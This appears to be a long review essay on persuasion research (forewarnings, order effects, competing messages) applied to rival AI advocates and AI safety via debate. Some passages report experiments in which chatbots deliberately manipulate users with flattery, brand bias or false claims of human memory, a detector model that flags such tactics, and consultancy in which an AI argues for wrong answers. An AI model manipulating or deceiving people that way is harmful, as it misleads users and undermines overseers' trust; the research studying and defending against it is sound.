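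Researchers also don't know how long the protection lasts. In each of these AI experiments, people saw one warning and had one conversation, and Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think their disclosure might become less effective as users get used to it. In computer security, people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, although varying the warnings' appearance slows this decline. Users could likewise soon stop reading a notice that appears at the top of every chat.

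### Warnings during the conversation

A tool that warns people only when it detects something suspicious would interrupt them less often and at a more useful moment. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built one as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. A separate language model checks each chatbot message for five manipulative tactics, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. When it detects one, the dog barks and names the suspected tactic.

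The researchers tested the dog on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and prepared a presentation with a chatbot's help. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used one of the tactics to steer them. For instance, it described one hotel warmly and a cheaper, better-reviewed one in a single flat sentence.

| Kind of warning | Share of the chatbot's steering that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
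| Alert during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Requiring a reply may have been more annoying than helpful, but the two alerts did not differ significantly from each other. Giving other participants a briefing on the five tactics before they started did not significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot. This result fits poorly with the other studies of advance warnings. However, each group had only about 30 people, and everyone, including those given no warning, had a button for reporting manipulative messages, which may itself have put them on their guard.

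Four in five participants never reported a manipulative message, even though the warnings changed what some of them did. People may therefore resist manipulation without being able, or bothering, to point it out. Researchers who only ask people whether they noticed manipulation could miss the benefit of a warning.

The hotel example looks like better judgement, because a cheaper hotel with better reviews was available. Confirming this would require checking that people with the dog still accepted the chatbot's good suggestions. The detector can also make mistakes, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information.

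A rival AI advocate can alert the audience when its opponent has just left something out, much as the dog does, and it can also explain what is missing, which the dog can't. But the dog's makers have no stake in which hotel people choose, whereas a rival advocate gains by objecting to fair arguments as well as unfair ones. An audience that treats each objection as a neutral alert will sometimes reject a sound argument.

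### Two announced advocates

Announcing that two AI systems will argue opposite sides warns people about both of them, which complicates any comparison with a single advocate. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot with an undisclosed aim moved people by 12.6 points, and disclosing its aim and instructions reduced that by 6.3 points without any rival. Suppose an audience that hears the chatbot openly debate a rival moves by only 5 points. Disclosure would account for 6.3 points of the 7.6-point reduction, leaving 1.3 for the rival's arguments.

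To separate the effect of the warning from the effect of hearing a second advocate, researchers need a group who hear one advocate and know that it has an assigned side. Consultancy, in which a single AI advocate argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which may be true or false, can provide this comparison, but only if the judge knows about the assignment. The reverse test, with two advocates and no warning, is hardly possible, because anyone who hears two systems defend contrary answers will soon work out that each is arguing a side.

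None of these studies shows how a warning about both sides affects an audience. If it reduced each advocate's influence as a warning about one advocate does, fewer listeners would change their minds in either direction. Suppose again that 50 of 100 listeners start with the right answer, and that without a warning the correct advocate would win over 20 of the others while its rival would win over 10 of those who were right. Accuracy would rise to 60 per cent. If the warning halved both numbers, accuracy would rise only to 55 per cent, so a warning that affected both advocates equally would still reduce what the audience gained from the debate.

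The warning could do more harm among people with strong opinions. Warned listeners tend to look for objections to the opposing case, and in a debate the advocate on their own side supplies them. These listeners might scrutinise the opposing side, accept their own and leave more certain of what they already thought. Listeners without an opinion have nothing to defend, so the warning may do little more than encourage some healthy caution about both speakers.

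## Who speaks first: Miller and Campbell's mock trial and its successors

If the order of messages affects what an audience concludes, an organiser could give one of two rival AI advocates an advantage just by choosing who speaks first. Psychologists call an advantage for the first message a primacy effect and an advantage for the last message a recency effect.

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue, then one arguing the other side. The document they read first influenced them more, whichever side it took, and Lund called this the law of primacy in persuasion.

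The law lasted about 25 years, until Harvey Cromwell reported in 1950 that the later of two arguments had more influence. Hovland and his colleagues then devoted much of a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*, to the disagreement. According to Smith's *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies from this period found primacy, others found recency and some found neither. In *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (1968), Lawson concluded that primacy occurs only under certain conditions.

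### One trial, four timings

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell thought that timing might explain the conflict. For an experiment published in 1959, they used the transcript of a lawsuit seeking damages over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they rearranged it into two opposing messages, with all the material supporting the plaintiff in one long block and all the material supporting the defence in another. Some people received the plaintiff's block first and others the defence's, so a stronger case for one side could not be mistaken for an effect of order.

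Miller and Campbell also varied the time between the blocks and the time between the second block and the request for an opinion.

| Time between the two sides | Time before people gave an opinion | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | A week | The first |
| A week | None | The second |
| A week | A week | Neither |

An audience that hears two AI advocates in one sitting and decides immediately fits the first row, where order made no difference. A voter who watches such a contest a week before polling day is closer to the second row. Someone who talks to one campaign's chatbot this week and its rival's next week, just before voting, fits the third.

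Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment on the Soviet bomb also belongs in the third row, so its second speaker had the most favourable timing. But forgetting can't be the main reason the one-sided programme's effect collapsed, because the effect lasted among students who heard no reply.

### The forgetting model

Miller and Campbell explained their results with the forgetting curve, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If a message's influence on opinion fades the same way, a message heard a week ago has already lost most of the influence it will lose, while one heard a minute ago has lost almost none. The second speaker should therefore have the advantage, provided that there was a gap between the two messages and people give their opinion soon after the second.

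This explains recency but not primacy, so the model also needs the assumption that the first message leaves more behind once the rapid fading is over. Smith suggests this may be because the first message interferes with how people process the second.

An invented example shows how the two assumptions work together. Let t be the number of days since someone heard a message, and suppose its remaining strength is:

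- first message: 0.30 + 0.50e^(−0.3t)
- second message: 0.25 + 0.55e^(−0.3t)

Both messages start at 0.80. The part containing e (about 2.718) shrinks by roughly a quarter each day, so the first message settles at 0.30 and the second at 0.25.

| Timing | First message | Second message | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, measured at once | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| Together, measured a week later | 0.36 | 0.32 | First, by 0.04 |
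| A week apart, measured at once | 0.36 | 0.80 | Second, by 0.44 |
| A week apart, measured a week later | 0.31 | 0.32 | Second, by 0.01 |

The pattern matches the four results, with the last row a near tie. The recency effect here is about ten times as large as the primacy effect. Recency comes from the rapid early fading, while primacy comes only from the small difference between 0.30 and 0.25. Without that difference, the first message would not come out ahead at any timing.

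Primacy also takes time to appear. If two AI advocates spoke an hour apart and the audience decided straight away, the second would lead by less than 0.01 on these curves. If one spoke right after the other and people decided the next day, the first would lead by about 0.01. Even when the messages are a week apart, the second leads for only about eight days after people hear it, and then the first overtakes it.

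"Forgetting" may be a misleading name, because the curves might describe how a message's influence on opinion fades rather than how memory does. LibreTexts reports that when a week separated the two sides, people remembered much more about the later one, as the model implies. But Smith writes that memory was not a strong predictor of persuasion in this research. A listener can forget every argument about the vaporizer and still feel that the manufacturer was at fault, or remember the arguments and no longer find them convincing.

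### Testing the two predictions

The model predicts that a longer gap between the speakers should increase recency, and that a longer wait before people give their opinion should reduce it. Chester Insko tested both predictions in 1964, and his results supported them.

Warner Wilson and Howard Miller's experiment with 320 students, published in 1968, supported only one of the model's two predictions. Waiting to measure opinions reduced recency, but a gap between the arguments did not increase it. The
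second result is a problem for the model, which says the gap creates recency. If the last speaker has an advantage even when the first message has had no time to fade, something other than fading must produce it.

Wilson and Miller's failure to find an effect of the gap isn't conclusive, though. If they divided their students evenly among four timings and two orders, they had 40 in each group, and could reliably have detected only a change of about 0.6 standard deviations or more in the order effect. That is large for persuasion research, but judging by the third row of the invented example, the model's supporters would expect a large change.

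Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied the question in 2010 with political messages. When people received competing messages at the same time, the messages tended to cancel each other out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Insko had found the same pattern, but Wilson and Miller had not.

Chong and Druckman also found an exception in an experiment on the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded police surveillance after the September 11 attacks. They asked some people to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and others to rate how dynamic the wording was. The first group, who evaluated the law as they read, held more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. Apparently, an opinion people have already worked out fades more slowly than an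 impression they have to reconstruct later.

The persuasive effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems likewise mostly faded within months. If a campaign's chatbot talked to voters in spring, little of its effect would remain by autumn for a rival's chatbot to overcome. But those experiments included no opponent, so they don't show how much of an earlier effect remains after people hear an opposing argument.

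### Listeners who think and listeners who don't

Chong and Druckman's exception resembles a result that Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener published in 1994. They gave people opposing messages and varied how much the issue affected them personally. The first message had more influence when the issue affected people a great deal, and the last had more when it affected them little.

Haugtvedt and Wegener explained this with the elaboration likelihood model. People who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion and use it to find fault with the second, while people who hardly think form a weak opinion that the next speaker can easily replace. Smith summarises the work of Wegener and his colleagues in the same way, with primacy when people are willing and able to think and recency when they aren't.

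Hovland had concluded in 1957 that order matters more for people with a weak desire to understand than for people with a strong one (quoted in Krugman, 1965). Thinking changes the size of the order effect in his account and its direction in the later one. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Smith describes, is closer to Hovland's view, because both primacy and recency tend to shrink when people feel responsible for a judgement or think it important.

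The effect of order also depends on how the arguments are divided. In 2001 Petty, Zakary Tormala and colleagues had people read arguments for and against an exam policy. When the arguments were grouped into separate chunks, people who enjoy thinking showed primacy and people who don't showed recency. Without the grouping, both patterns reversed. Perhaps people who expect a case to end form an opinion when it does and then defend it, whereas people who see a continuous stream of arguments have no obvious place to stop and decide.

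Someone judging an AI debate is presumably more attentive than a person half-listening to an advertisement, so Haugtvedt and Wegener's result suggests that the advocate who opens has a small advantage. But AI debaters usually alternate short turns instead of giving one long speech each, and the chunking result suggests that this could remove or even reverse the advantage.

Listeners may also expect a speaker's best arguments to come at a particular point. *Inferring the importance of arguments* proposes that people apply the rules of ordinary conversation and give extra weight to arguments that come where they expect the important ones. An audience told that closing statements will contain the decisive evidence may listen to them differently, so an organiser could unintentionally create an order effect by explaining the format.

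### Mock trials with different answers

In closing arguments under American federal rules, the prosecution speaks first, the defence responds and the prosecution replies, while German law gives the defendant the last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, reviewed the experiments on order in legal cases and found the results too mixed to predict which side would benefit.

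They describe a 1962 experiment by Insko that connects order with the choice between one-sided and two-sided messages. Mock jurors read statements from the prosecution and the defence. Each statement either gave only its own side's case or also discussed and dismissed the other side's evidence. Insko found recency when a one-sided statement came first and a refutational one second. He found primacy when the refutational statement came first, at least among jurors who knew from the start that the facts were in dispute.

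In both cases, the side that answered its opponent did better. The apparent advantage of speaking first or last may therefore be due to refutation, which came last in one comparison and first in the other. An AI advocate that speaks first can also use refutation to inoculate listeners against its rival, as McGuire did with his students. An experimenter who saw only the final opinions might also attribute that result to primacy.

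Other mock trials differ in how closely they imitate a court. Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and a colleague found recency in three of their four conditions in 1972. Pennington (1982) argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that such experiments did not follow courtroom procedure closely enough. When he varied the order of witnesses and testimony within the structure of a criminal trial, he found primacy. Yet *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports recency and no primacy. Participants read about a homicide, with strong evidence such as a video confession and weaker evidence such as eyewitness testimony. They returned more guilty verdicts when the last item was strong.

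That result gives an advocate a reason to save its best evidence for the end. But the evidence in that experiment did not come from two speakers who could answer each other. If an AI advocate saves its strongest point for the final turn, its rival cannot rebut it. This may persuade more people but make it harder for them to judge whether the point is sound.

### Asking for an opinion halfway through

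In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered a different explanation of order effects. They expected recency in people who revise their opinion after every new message and primacy in people who wait until they have heard everything.

A listener's support for a policy might start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with each speaker moving it halfway towards their own end of the scale. If the supporter speaks first, it rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If the opponent speaks first, it falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5. The speakers are equally persuasive, but the last one wins both times because the first leaves more room for movement in the other direction. This doesn't depend on forgetting, so it could explain recency even when one speaker follows the other immediately. A listener who waits until the end to judge starts from the first message and usually adjusts too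 little for the rest, which favours the first speaker.

Engel and colleagues' own experiments partly tested what happens when people form a view midway. Participants read the facts of a theft from a company safe, one at a time, and could not go back. In the second experiment, 332 people saw the incriminating facts first, the exonerating facts first or a mixture. The researchers asked some of them for a provisional verdict after half the evidence. The table gives estimates for that group from the researchers' statistical model.

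| Order of the evidence | Provisional verdict of guilty | Final verdict of guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating facts first | 60.5% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating facts first | 11.9% | 57.6% |

People who began with the incriminating facts were the most likely to favour conviction halfway through and the least likely at the end. If anything, they overcorrected for their early opinion rather than clinging to it. Giving a provisional verdict made no significant difference to the order effect, which also appeared among people who had not given one. In an earlier experiment with 221 people, the results went in the same direction, but order significantly affected only estimates of the probability of guilt, not verdicts.

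Engel and colleagues designed the case so that, by their calculations, the evidence as a whole made guilt more than 99.9 per cent probable. If a guilty verdict counts as correct, reordering the same facts raised accuracy from about 33 to 58 per cent. The recency effect favoured the correct verdict only because the researchers had put the incriminating facts last. If the defendant had been innocent, the same order and an equally strong recency effect would have produced more wrongful convictions.

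### Trust ratings in the homeopathy experiments

A question asked between two messages can matter more when it is about trust. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Most of them read two short texts, in varying order. One described individual studies that had found evidence for homeopathy, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it to be no better than a placebo. Between the texts, people in the first two experiments rated how trustworthy they found scientific research on homeopathy, but only some people in the third did.

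Afterwards, everyone chose one of three statements: that homeopathy works better than a placebo for mild to moderate illnesses, that it doesn't, or that they had no idea.

| Experiment | Trust rating between the texts | Extra share who chose "doesn't" when the favourable studies came first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 16 points |
| 2 | Yes | 15 points |
| 3 | Yes | 18 points |
| 3 | No | −3 points |

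With the rating, it was clearly better to begin with the studies that supported people's beliefs. Without it, order made no significant difference.

The researchers attribute this to people's desire to be consistent. Someone who has just read about encouraging studies will rate research on homeopathy as fairly trustworthy. When the next text reports that this same research contradicts their belief, they can't easily dismiss it. People who read the unwelcome conclusion first gave lower ratings, which gave them an excuse to dismiss it. The explanation fits another pattern among people who read the favourable studies first: those who changed their minds tended to keep their trust rating steady, while those who held on to their belief tended to lower it.

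Hogarth and Einhorn's theory would also predict recency here, because the rating makes people pause and assess their view after the first text. The experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, but asking people to rate something irrelevant to trust, such as how clearly the text was written, would help. If consistency is responsible, that rating should not produce an order effect.

These texts formed one two-sided message, with an overall conclusion against homeopathy. A single text giving only that conclusion changed the most minds in the third experiment. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse on at least one measure. The exception presented the favourable studies first, with a trust rating afterwards. Communicators who acknowledge studies that conflict with their conclusion may therefore be less persuasive, and putting those studies first doesn't prevent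 this unless people also commit themselves to trusting the research.

Xu and Petty's study on mask-wearing conflicts with the advice to put the acknowledgement first. They found that acknowledging the listener's side worked better at the end of a message. However, they measured openness to the other view, and their version with the acknowledgement first immediately announced that the speaker would explain why masks were important. Listeners who know what a concession is leading up to may not feel much affirmed by it.

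The trust effect probably carries over poorly to rival AI advocates. Homeopathy supporters rated their trust in research that both texts relied on, so expressing trust after the first text committed them to taking the second seriously. A judge who says that the first AI advocate seems trustworthy has made no such commitment to its opponent, and may find it harder to side with the opponent later. Researchers who collect ratings during a debate should therefore run some debates without them to check whether the ratings affect the result.

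### Taking turns in an AI debate

AI debaters can speak in sequence or simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's latest argument before writing its own. In a simultaneous debate, both write their arguments for a round without seeing the other's, so they can respond only to earlier rounds.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four language models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with three turns each of about 200 words. The only judge was a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers could not measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers.

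The second debater won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in five of the six pairings of models. In Miller and Campbell's trial, neither side gained an advantage when the two were heard together. But their two blocks of testimony did not respond to each other's wording, whereas the second debater could answer everything the first had written. Over three rounds, the second debater can respond to three arguments, but the first can respond to only two because the debate ends with the second debater's turn.

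The second debater may also have succeeded because openers often picked the side that was harder to defend. In the sequential debates, the model that opened also chose its side. Carro and colleagues told it that the judge had a particular personality, which they had designed to conflict with the model's own views, and models often switched sides to suit this judge. The real judge had no such personality and was instructed to be objective. The researchers reran each debate with the other model opening, but if both models chose the harder side when they opened, the second debater got the easier one both times.

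This is more plausible because the judge, in repeated sequential debates on the same question, chose the same side 86 per cent of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Models were also more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. So the experiment is good evidence that this sequential format favoured the second debater, but weaker evidence that speaking second was the cause.

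With simultaneous turns, neither side gets an extra chance to reply, but the judge still has to read one argument first. Researchers deal with this by presenting the same debate twice, with the two arguments in each round swapped, and averaging the verdicts. This works only with simultaneous turns, because swapping the arguments in a sequential debate would put a rebuttal before the argument it rebuts. Most earlier researchers, including some who ran AI debates with human judges, combined simultaneous turns with swapped order.

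Swapping the advocates' order keeps it from favouring either one on average, but each judge still reads one of them first. Suppose that 80 per cent of judges weigh the arguments and pick the right answer three times in four, while the other 20 per cent side with whoever they read last. Then 80 per cent of all judges get the answer right when the correct advocate comes last and 60 per cent when it comes first, an average of 70 per cent. If all the judges had weighed the arguments this well, accuracy would have been 75 per cent, and swapping the order does not recover the missing five percentage points.

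A language model can judge a debate in both orders without remembering the first, but people do remember, so experiments with human judges have to give the two orders to different people. Someone using a debate to make their own decision can't average their verdict with that of a second judge who saw the other order. They can reread the transcript starting with the other side, which Engel and colleagues' participants were unable to do. That might weaken an effect of reading order, but in a sequential debate the first advocate would still have had no chance to reply to the second.

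## Debate compared with impartial presentation: the California experiment of 1953 and later studies of competing messages

An organiser who doesn't want either AI advocate to have the last word could replace both with a single system instructed to present the two sides impartially. The system would still have to describe one side first, but it wouldn't be arguing for either. The psychologists R. F. Jarrett and Alex Sherriffs compared debate with impartial presentation in an experiment at the University of California, published in January 1953.

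An impartial account differs from a two-sided message because its writer doesn't argue for either position.

### Five texts about men and women

William Allen summarised the experiment in *Research Abstracts*. The participants were 815 students on a course about personal and social adjustment. On a Friday they took an attitude test with a disguised purpose. The following Monday, each student read one of five texts and took the test again. Four of the texts discussed the relative value of men and women in American culture.

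| Text | Predicted effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Strong argument in favour of men | Movement towards men |
| Strong argument in favour of women | Movement towards women |
| Debate between the two positions | Movement towards the side the reader already favoured |
| Impartial account of both positions by one writer | Movement towards a more moderate view |
| Essay on an unrelated topic | None (control group) |

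The debate and the impartial account both gave the case for each side, but they are predicted to have opposite effects. For example, on a scale where 50 means that men and women are equally valuable and 100 strongly favours men, a student who started at 60 might move to 65 after the debate but to 55 after the impartial account.

The one-sided arguments moved students towards the position presented. The other two predictions held for the men, whose opinions moved further towards their existing bias after the debate and became more moderate after the impartial account.

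Jarrett and Sherriffs claimed only that their findings were "not inconsistent with" their hypotheses, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Allen's summary does not identify the non-significant differences or give the size of any shift, so even the men's results are only suggestive. If the researchers divided the students evenly and half were men, about 80 men read each text. With groups of that size, they could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more in how far two groups moved, which is large for a comparison between two forms of a message.

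Some of the moderation could also be drift towards milder answers on the second test, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. A comparison with the students who read the unrelated essay would reveal this, because they should have drifted too. Drift can't explain the debate result, because those opinions moved the other way.

Jarrett and Sherriffs also expected a debate to move people further the more emotionally involved they were in the topic, but could not test this because they had no satisfactory measure of involvement. This is unfortunate because people often want debates on topics that upset them.

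### The women's starting position

The women's results were hard to interpret because the women, too, favoured men on the first test. Jarrett and Sherriffs called this "rather surprising", though not completely unexpected.

To test whether a debate moves people towards their existing bias, a researcher has to know what that bias is. A woman in 1953 might have rated men more highly on the test and still felt some loyalty to her own sex. The prediction could then be made to fit a shift in either direction after the debate, since moving towards men would match her stated opinion and moving towards women might reflect her loyalty. The impartial account raises a similar problem, because a woman who moved towards the middle may have become more moderate or may have liked the arguments in favour of women.

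The same difficulty could arise with rival AI advocates. A resident might say in a survey that she supports a lower speed limit, but have a husband who drives a taxi. Her answer may not predict which advocate she will side with once the two start arguing.

### Two arguments about a Klan rally

Political scientists later studied competing messages as part of their research on framing. Klar, Robison and Druckman (2012), in *Political Dynamics of Framing*, describe a frame as the aspect of an issue that a speaker chooses to emphasise. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley ran an experiment in which they gave people information about a possible Ku Klux Klan rally. Those whose version stressed the Klan's right to free speech were more supportive of the rally than those whose version stressed public safety.

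Each person in that experiment received only one of the arguments. In work published in 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault gave people both at once, and the framing effect largely disappeared. People's answers instead depended on whether they generally cared more about free speech or public safety. Sniderman and Theriault suggested that hearing both arguments makes both positions equally easy to think of, so people can choose the one that matches their principles.

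Opposing arguments can also come from ordinary conversation. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people one of two conflicting arguments from political elites. Each argument moved opinions in the expected direction, but the effect disappeared once people heard conflicting arguments in conversation. An AI advocate with no official rival may therefore lose much of its influence if its listeners talk to one another afterwards.

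### Movement that an average can hide

Opposing messages may affect people even when they seem to cancel out, which is how researchers often describe results like Sniderman and Theriault's. The invented figures below show how this could happen. Of 200 people, 100 care more about free speech and 100 care more about safety.

| Arguments heard | Free-speech group in favour of the rally | Safety group in favour of the rally | Total in favour |
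|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Free speech only | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Safety only | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Half of the 200 people support the rally whether they hear both arguments or neither. But hearing both raises the number whose answer matches their values from 120 to 170. A researcher who looked only at total support would conclude that the arguments had no effect.

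The total stays the same here only because the audience is evenly divided. If 160 people cared more about free speech and 40 cared more about safety, support would rise from 56 per cent with no arguments to 71 per cent with both. It would rise because most of the audience had been reminded of a reason for the side they already leaned towards, not because either argument had become stronger.

This may be what happened to the men in California. If most of them already favoured men, a debate that reminded everyone of their own side's reasons would have moved the group's average further in that direction. Jarrett and Sherriffs would then have observed the same process as Sniderman and Theriault, but in an audience with different leanings. This is only a guess, because Jarrett and Sherriffs measured opinions about the topic itself, while Sniderman and Theriault related people's answers to their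 broader values.

Choosing the side that fits one's values makes sense when deciding whether to allow a rally, but it is much less useful when the question has a correct answer. Caring about free speech doesn't help anyone estimate how likely a rally is to turn violent.

Sniderman and Theriault's participants also received two arguments side by side, but did not hear each side rebut the other, as they would in a debate. Rival AI advocates would attack each other's arguments, and one might do it better.

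### A casino on election day

Chong and Druckman argued in 2007 that opposing arguments do not always cancel out, because one may be stronger than the other. Druckman tested this with a proposal for a state-owned casino that a candidate had made in the 2006 Illinois governor's race.

Before the election, Druckman asked people outside Illinois what came to mind when they thought about such a casino. He asked a second group, also from outside the state, how effective various arguments for and against it were. From their answers he chose a strong and a weak argument for each side.

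| | For the casino | Against the casino |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Economic benefits, such as money for education | Social costs, such as addiction and debt |
| Weak | Casinos are entertaining | Casinos are immoral |

On election day, he surveyed Illinois voters and randomly gave them different combinations of these arguments, or none. A single strong argument moved opinions in the expected direction, and weak arguments had no effect. As Sniderman and Theriault would have predicted, opinions did not change when voters received the strong argument from each side.

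But a strong argument easily beat even several weak ones. Voters who had read about the economic benefits were 41 per cent more likely to support the casino, despite also receiving weak arguments against it. Klar and colleagues don't specify what the 41 per cent is relative to. If 40 per cent of voters would otherwise have supported the casino, a relative increase of 41 per cent would bring support to about 56 per cent, and an increase of 41 percentage points to 81 per cent.

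Chong and Druckman's own experiments and later ones by other researchers produced similar results on urban sprawl, a hate-group rally, immigration, health care and the Patriot Act. In some of this research, a weak argument pushed people in the opposite direction from the one intended. The pattern therefore isn't limited to the casino issue, though an advocate still has to find out which arguments are strong on each new topic.

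The voters probably knew little about the casino proposal, because the campaign was mostly about corruption. People who have already heard the strongest arguments many times may react less to hearing one again. News coverage often supplies such arguments. Chong and Druckman found an average of about five frames per issue, many from opposing sides, in major newspapers' coverage of 14 issues.

### One strong argument or many claims

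Klar and colleagues conclude that repeating a message matters less than how strong it is. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems and humans were more persuasive when they made more factual claims.

The two results may be about different things. An AI system arguing for the casino could make 30 factual claims about tax revenue, school budgets and jobs, all supporting the single argument that the casino would help the economy. Those claims might strengthen an already strong argument, whereas Druckman's weak arguments raised considerations that voters didn't think important.

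Another possibility is that weak arguments have an effect too small for a survey to detect. Suppose each moves support by half a percentage point. Two or three would make no visible difference against a strong argument that moves it by 15 points, but 30 would cancel it out if their effects added up. Druckman's voters saw far fewer than 30. A rival AI advocate could easily produce that many, although an audience might take a long list of poor arguments as a sign that the advocate had nothing better.

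### What makes an argument strong

Chong and Druckman divide the strength of an argument into three parts. An argument is available if a person can see its connection to the issue, accessible if it comes to mind when the person thinks about the issue, and applicable if the person finds it compelling.

An argument must be available, accessible and applicable to change a person's opinion. A voter may know that some gamblers end up in debt, which makes the argument available, and a leaflet may remind him of it, which makes it accessible. But the leaflet will not change his opinion if he thinks gamblers' debts are their own business, because he will not consider the argument applicable.

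When two advocates compete, each will bring their own argument to the audience's mind, so neither argument will come to mind much more easily than the other. The result should then depend mainly on which argument the audience finds more compelling. With a single advocate, a mediocre argument may succeed because listeners don't think of an opposing one.

Druckman measured the strength of the arguments by asking people to rate them. He avoided the most obvious circularity, because the raters were not the voters he later tried to persuade. Even so, the experiment mainly shows that arguments one group of Americans considers effective will work on another group. It doesn't explain why they work and, as O'Keefe warned about similar pretests, a strong argument need not be a sound one. For example, the promise of money for education counts as strong whether or not a casino would pay for schools.

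Two AI advocates that run on the same model will probably both find the strongest familiar arguments for their sides. If each side has a good one, the average opinion may hardly move, as with the arguments about the casino's economic benefits and social costs. If only one side has a good argument, the other advocate will be at a disadvantage even though it is equally able.

The weaker side could look for a new argument, but human lobbyists rarely change the terms of a dispute. Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun followed 98 issues for nearly two years and judged that only four had been reframed to any degree. Limited resources were among the obstacles. AI makes it easier to come up with new arguments, but an argument that nobody has connected with the issue before starts with low availability.

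### The same arguments from one presenter or two advocates

Suppose an AI system writes one paragraph for a lower speed limit and one against it. An organiser could present both as the work of one impartial system, or each as the work of a committed advocate. Readers might react differently to the same words for several reasons.

Every argument in a debate belongs to a side, so a reader who already opposes the lower limit can pick out the opposing side's paragraph and search it for faults. This is harder with an impartial account, because the reader would have to distrust a writer who has just stated the reader's own view fairly. In the homeopathy experiments, believers similarly found unwelcome research harder to dismiss once they had expressed trust in research that pleased them.

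Readers may also take the format as a hint about the right answer. A writer who presents two positions without choosing between them seems to suggest that both have some merit, and readers may move towards the middle because they respect the writer's judgement. Two advocates who each insist that the other is wrong imply that readers ought to pick one. If so, the men in California who became more moderate did not necessarily weigh the arguments more carefully than the men who read the debate.

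Readers who know that both advocates have assigned sides may also discount both for that reason and rely more on their earlier opinions. This would help explain why a debate leaves people closer to their original side than an impartial account does, but not why a debate would move them further towards that side.

An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by keeping the two paragraphs the same and varying who seems to have written them.

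| | Described as impartial | Described as assigned to argue |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | It explains both positions | It argues for each position in turn |
| Two AI systems | Each explains one position | Each argues for one position |

If readers become more moderate whenever the systems are described as impartial, the number of systems doesn't matter. If they become more moderate whenever there is only one system, having two separate speakers makes people take sides.

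The experiment should also include factual questions, because people can become more moderate without becoming more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 people lean towards the right answer. If an impartial account made all 100 less confident, or a debate made all 100 more confident, 60 would still choose correctly because no one had switched sides.

Outside such an experiment, the arguments would rarely be identical, because an impartial system has to choose which arguments to include for each side. An account of the Illinois casino that mentioned its economic benefits and the view that gambling is immoral would look balanced, but in Druckman's survey a pairing of that kind moved voters towards the casino. An AI advocate assigned to oppose the casino would have had good reason to raise addiction and debt instead.

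## AI debates before human judges

Researchers who study AI debate usually pick questions with a known answer, so they can check whether hearing two opposed AI systems helps people find it. The voters who read about the Illinois casino were choosing a policy, which had no known answer to check against.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems, each trying only to win, answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

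"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know either fact beforehand, because each system had a reason to bring up the one that weakened its opponent's case.

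Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with a mathematical argument. Suppose a system gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them all, but the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range and say which one is false. Each challenge halves the range in dispute, so after about 20 challenges the two systems disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle a very large class of problems, including many that the judge could never solve alone.

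The argument works only if the judge can check the last step. A debate about vaccines rarely narrows to a question as simple as whether a number is prime, and a listener who can't verify any of the claims has to judge by other signs.

### Adding a single advocate for comparison

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, a format with a single advocate, to find out what an opponent contributes. The judge sees two possible answers, and the researchers randomly choose which one the consultant defends, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time.

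In each debate, the judge first stated how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. Consultancies followed the same pattern with one expert, who could write twice as much per turn as a debater so that the judge could receive the same amount of text in both formats.

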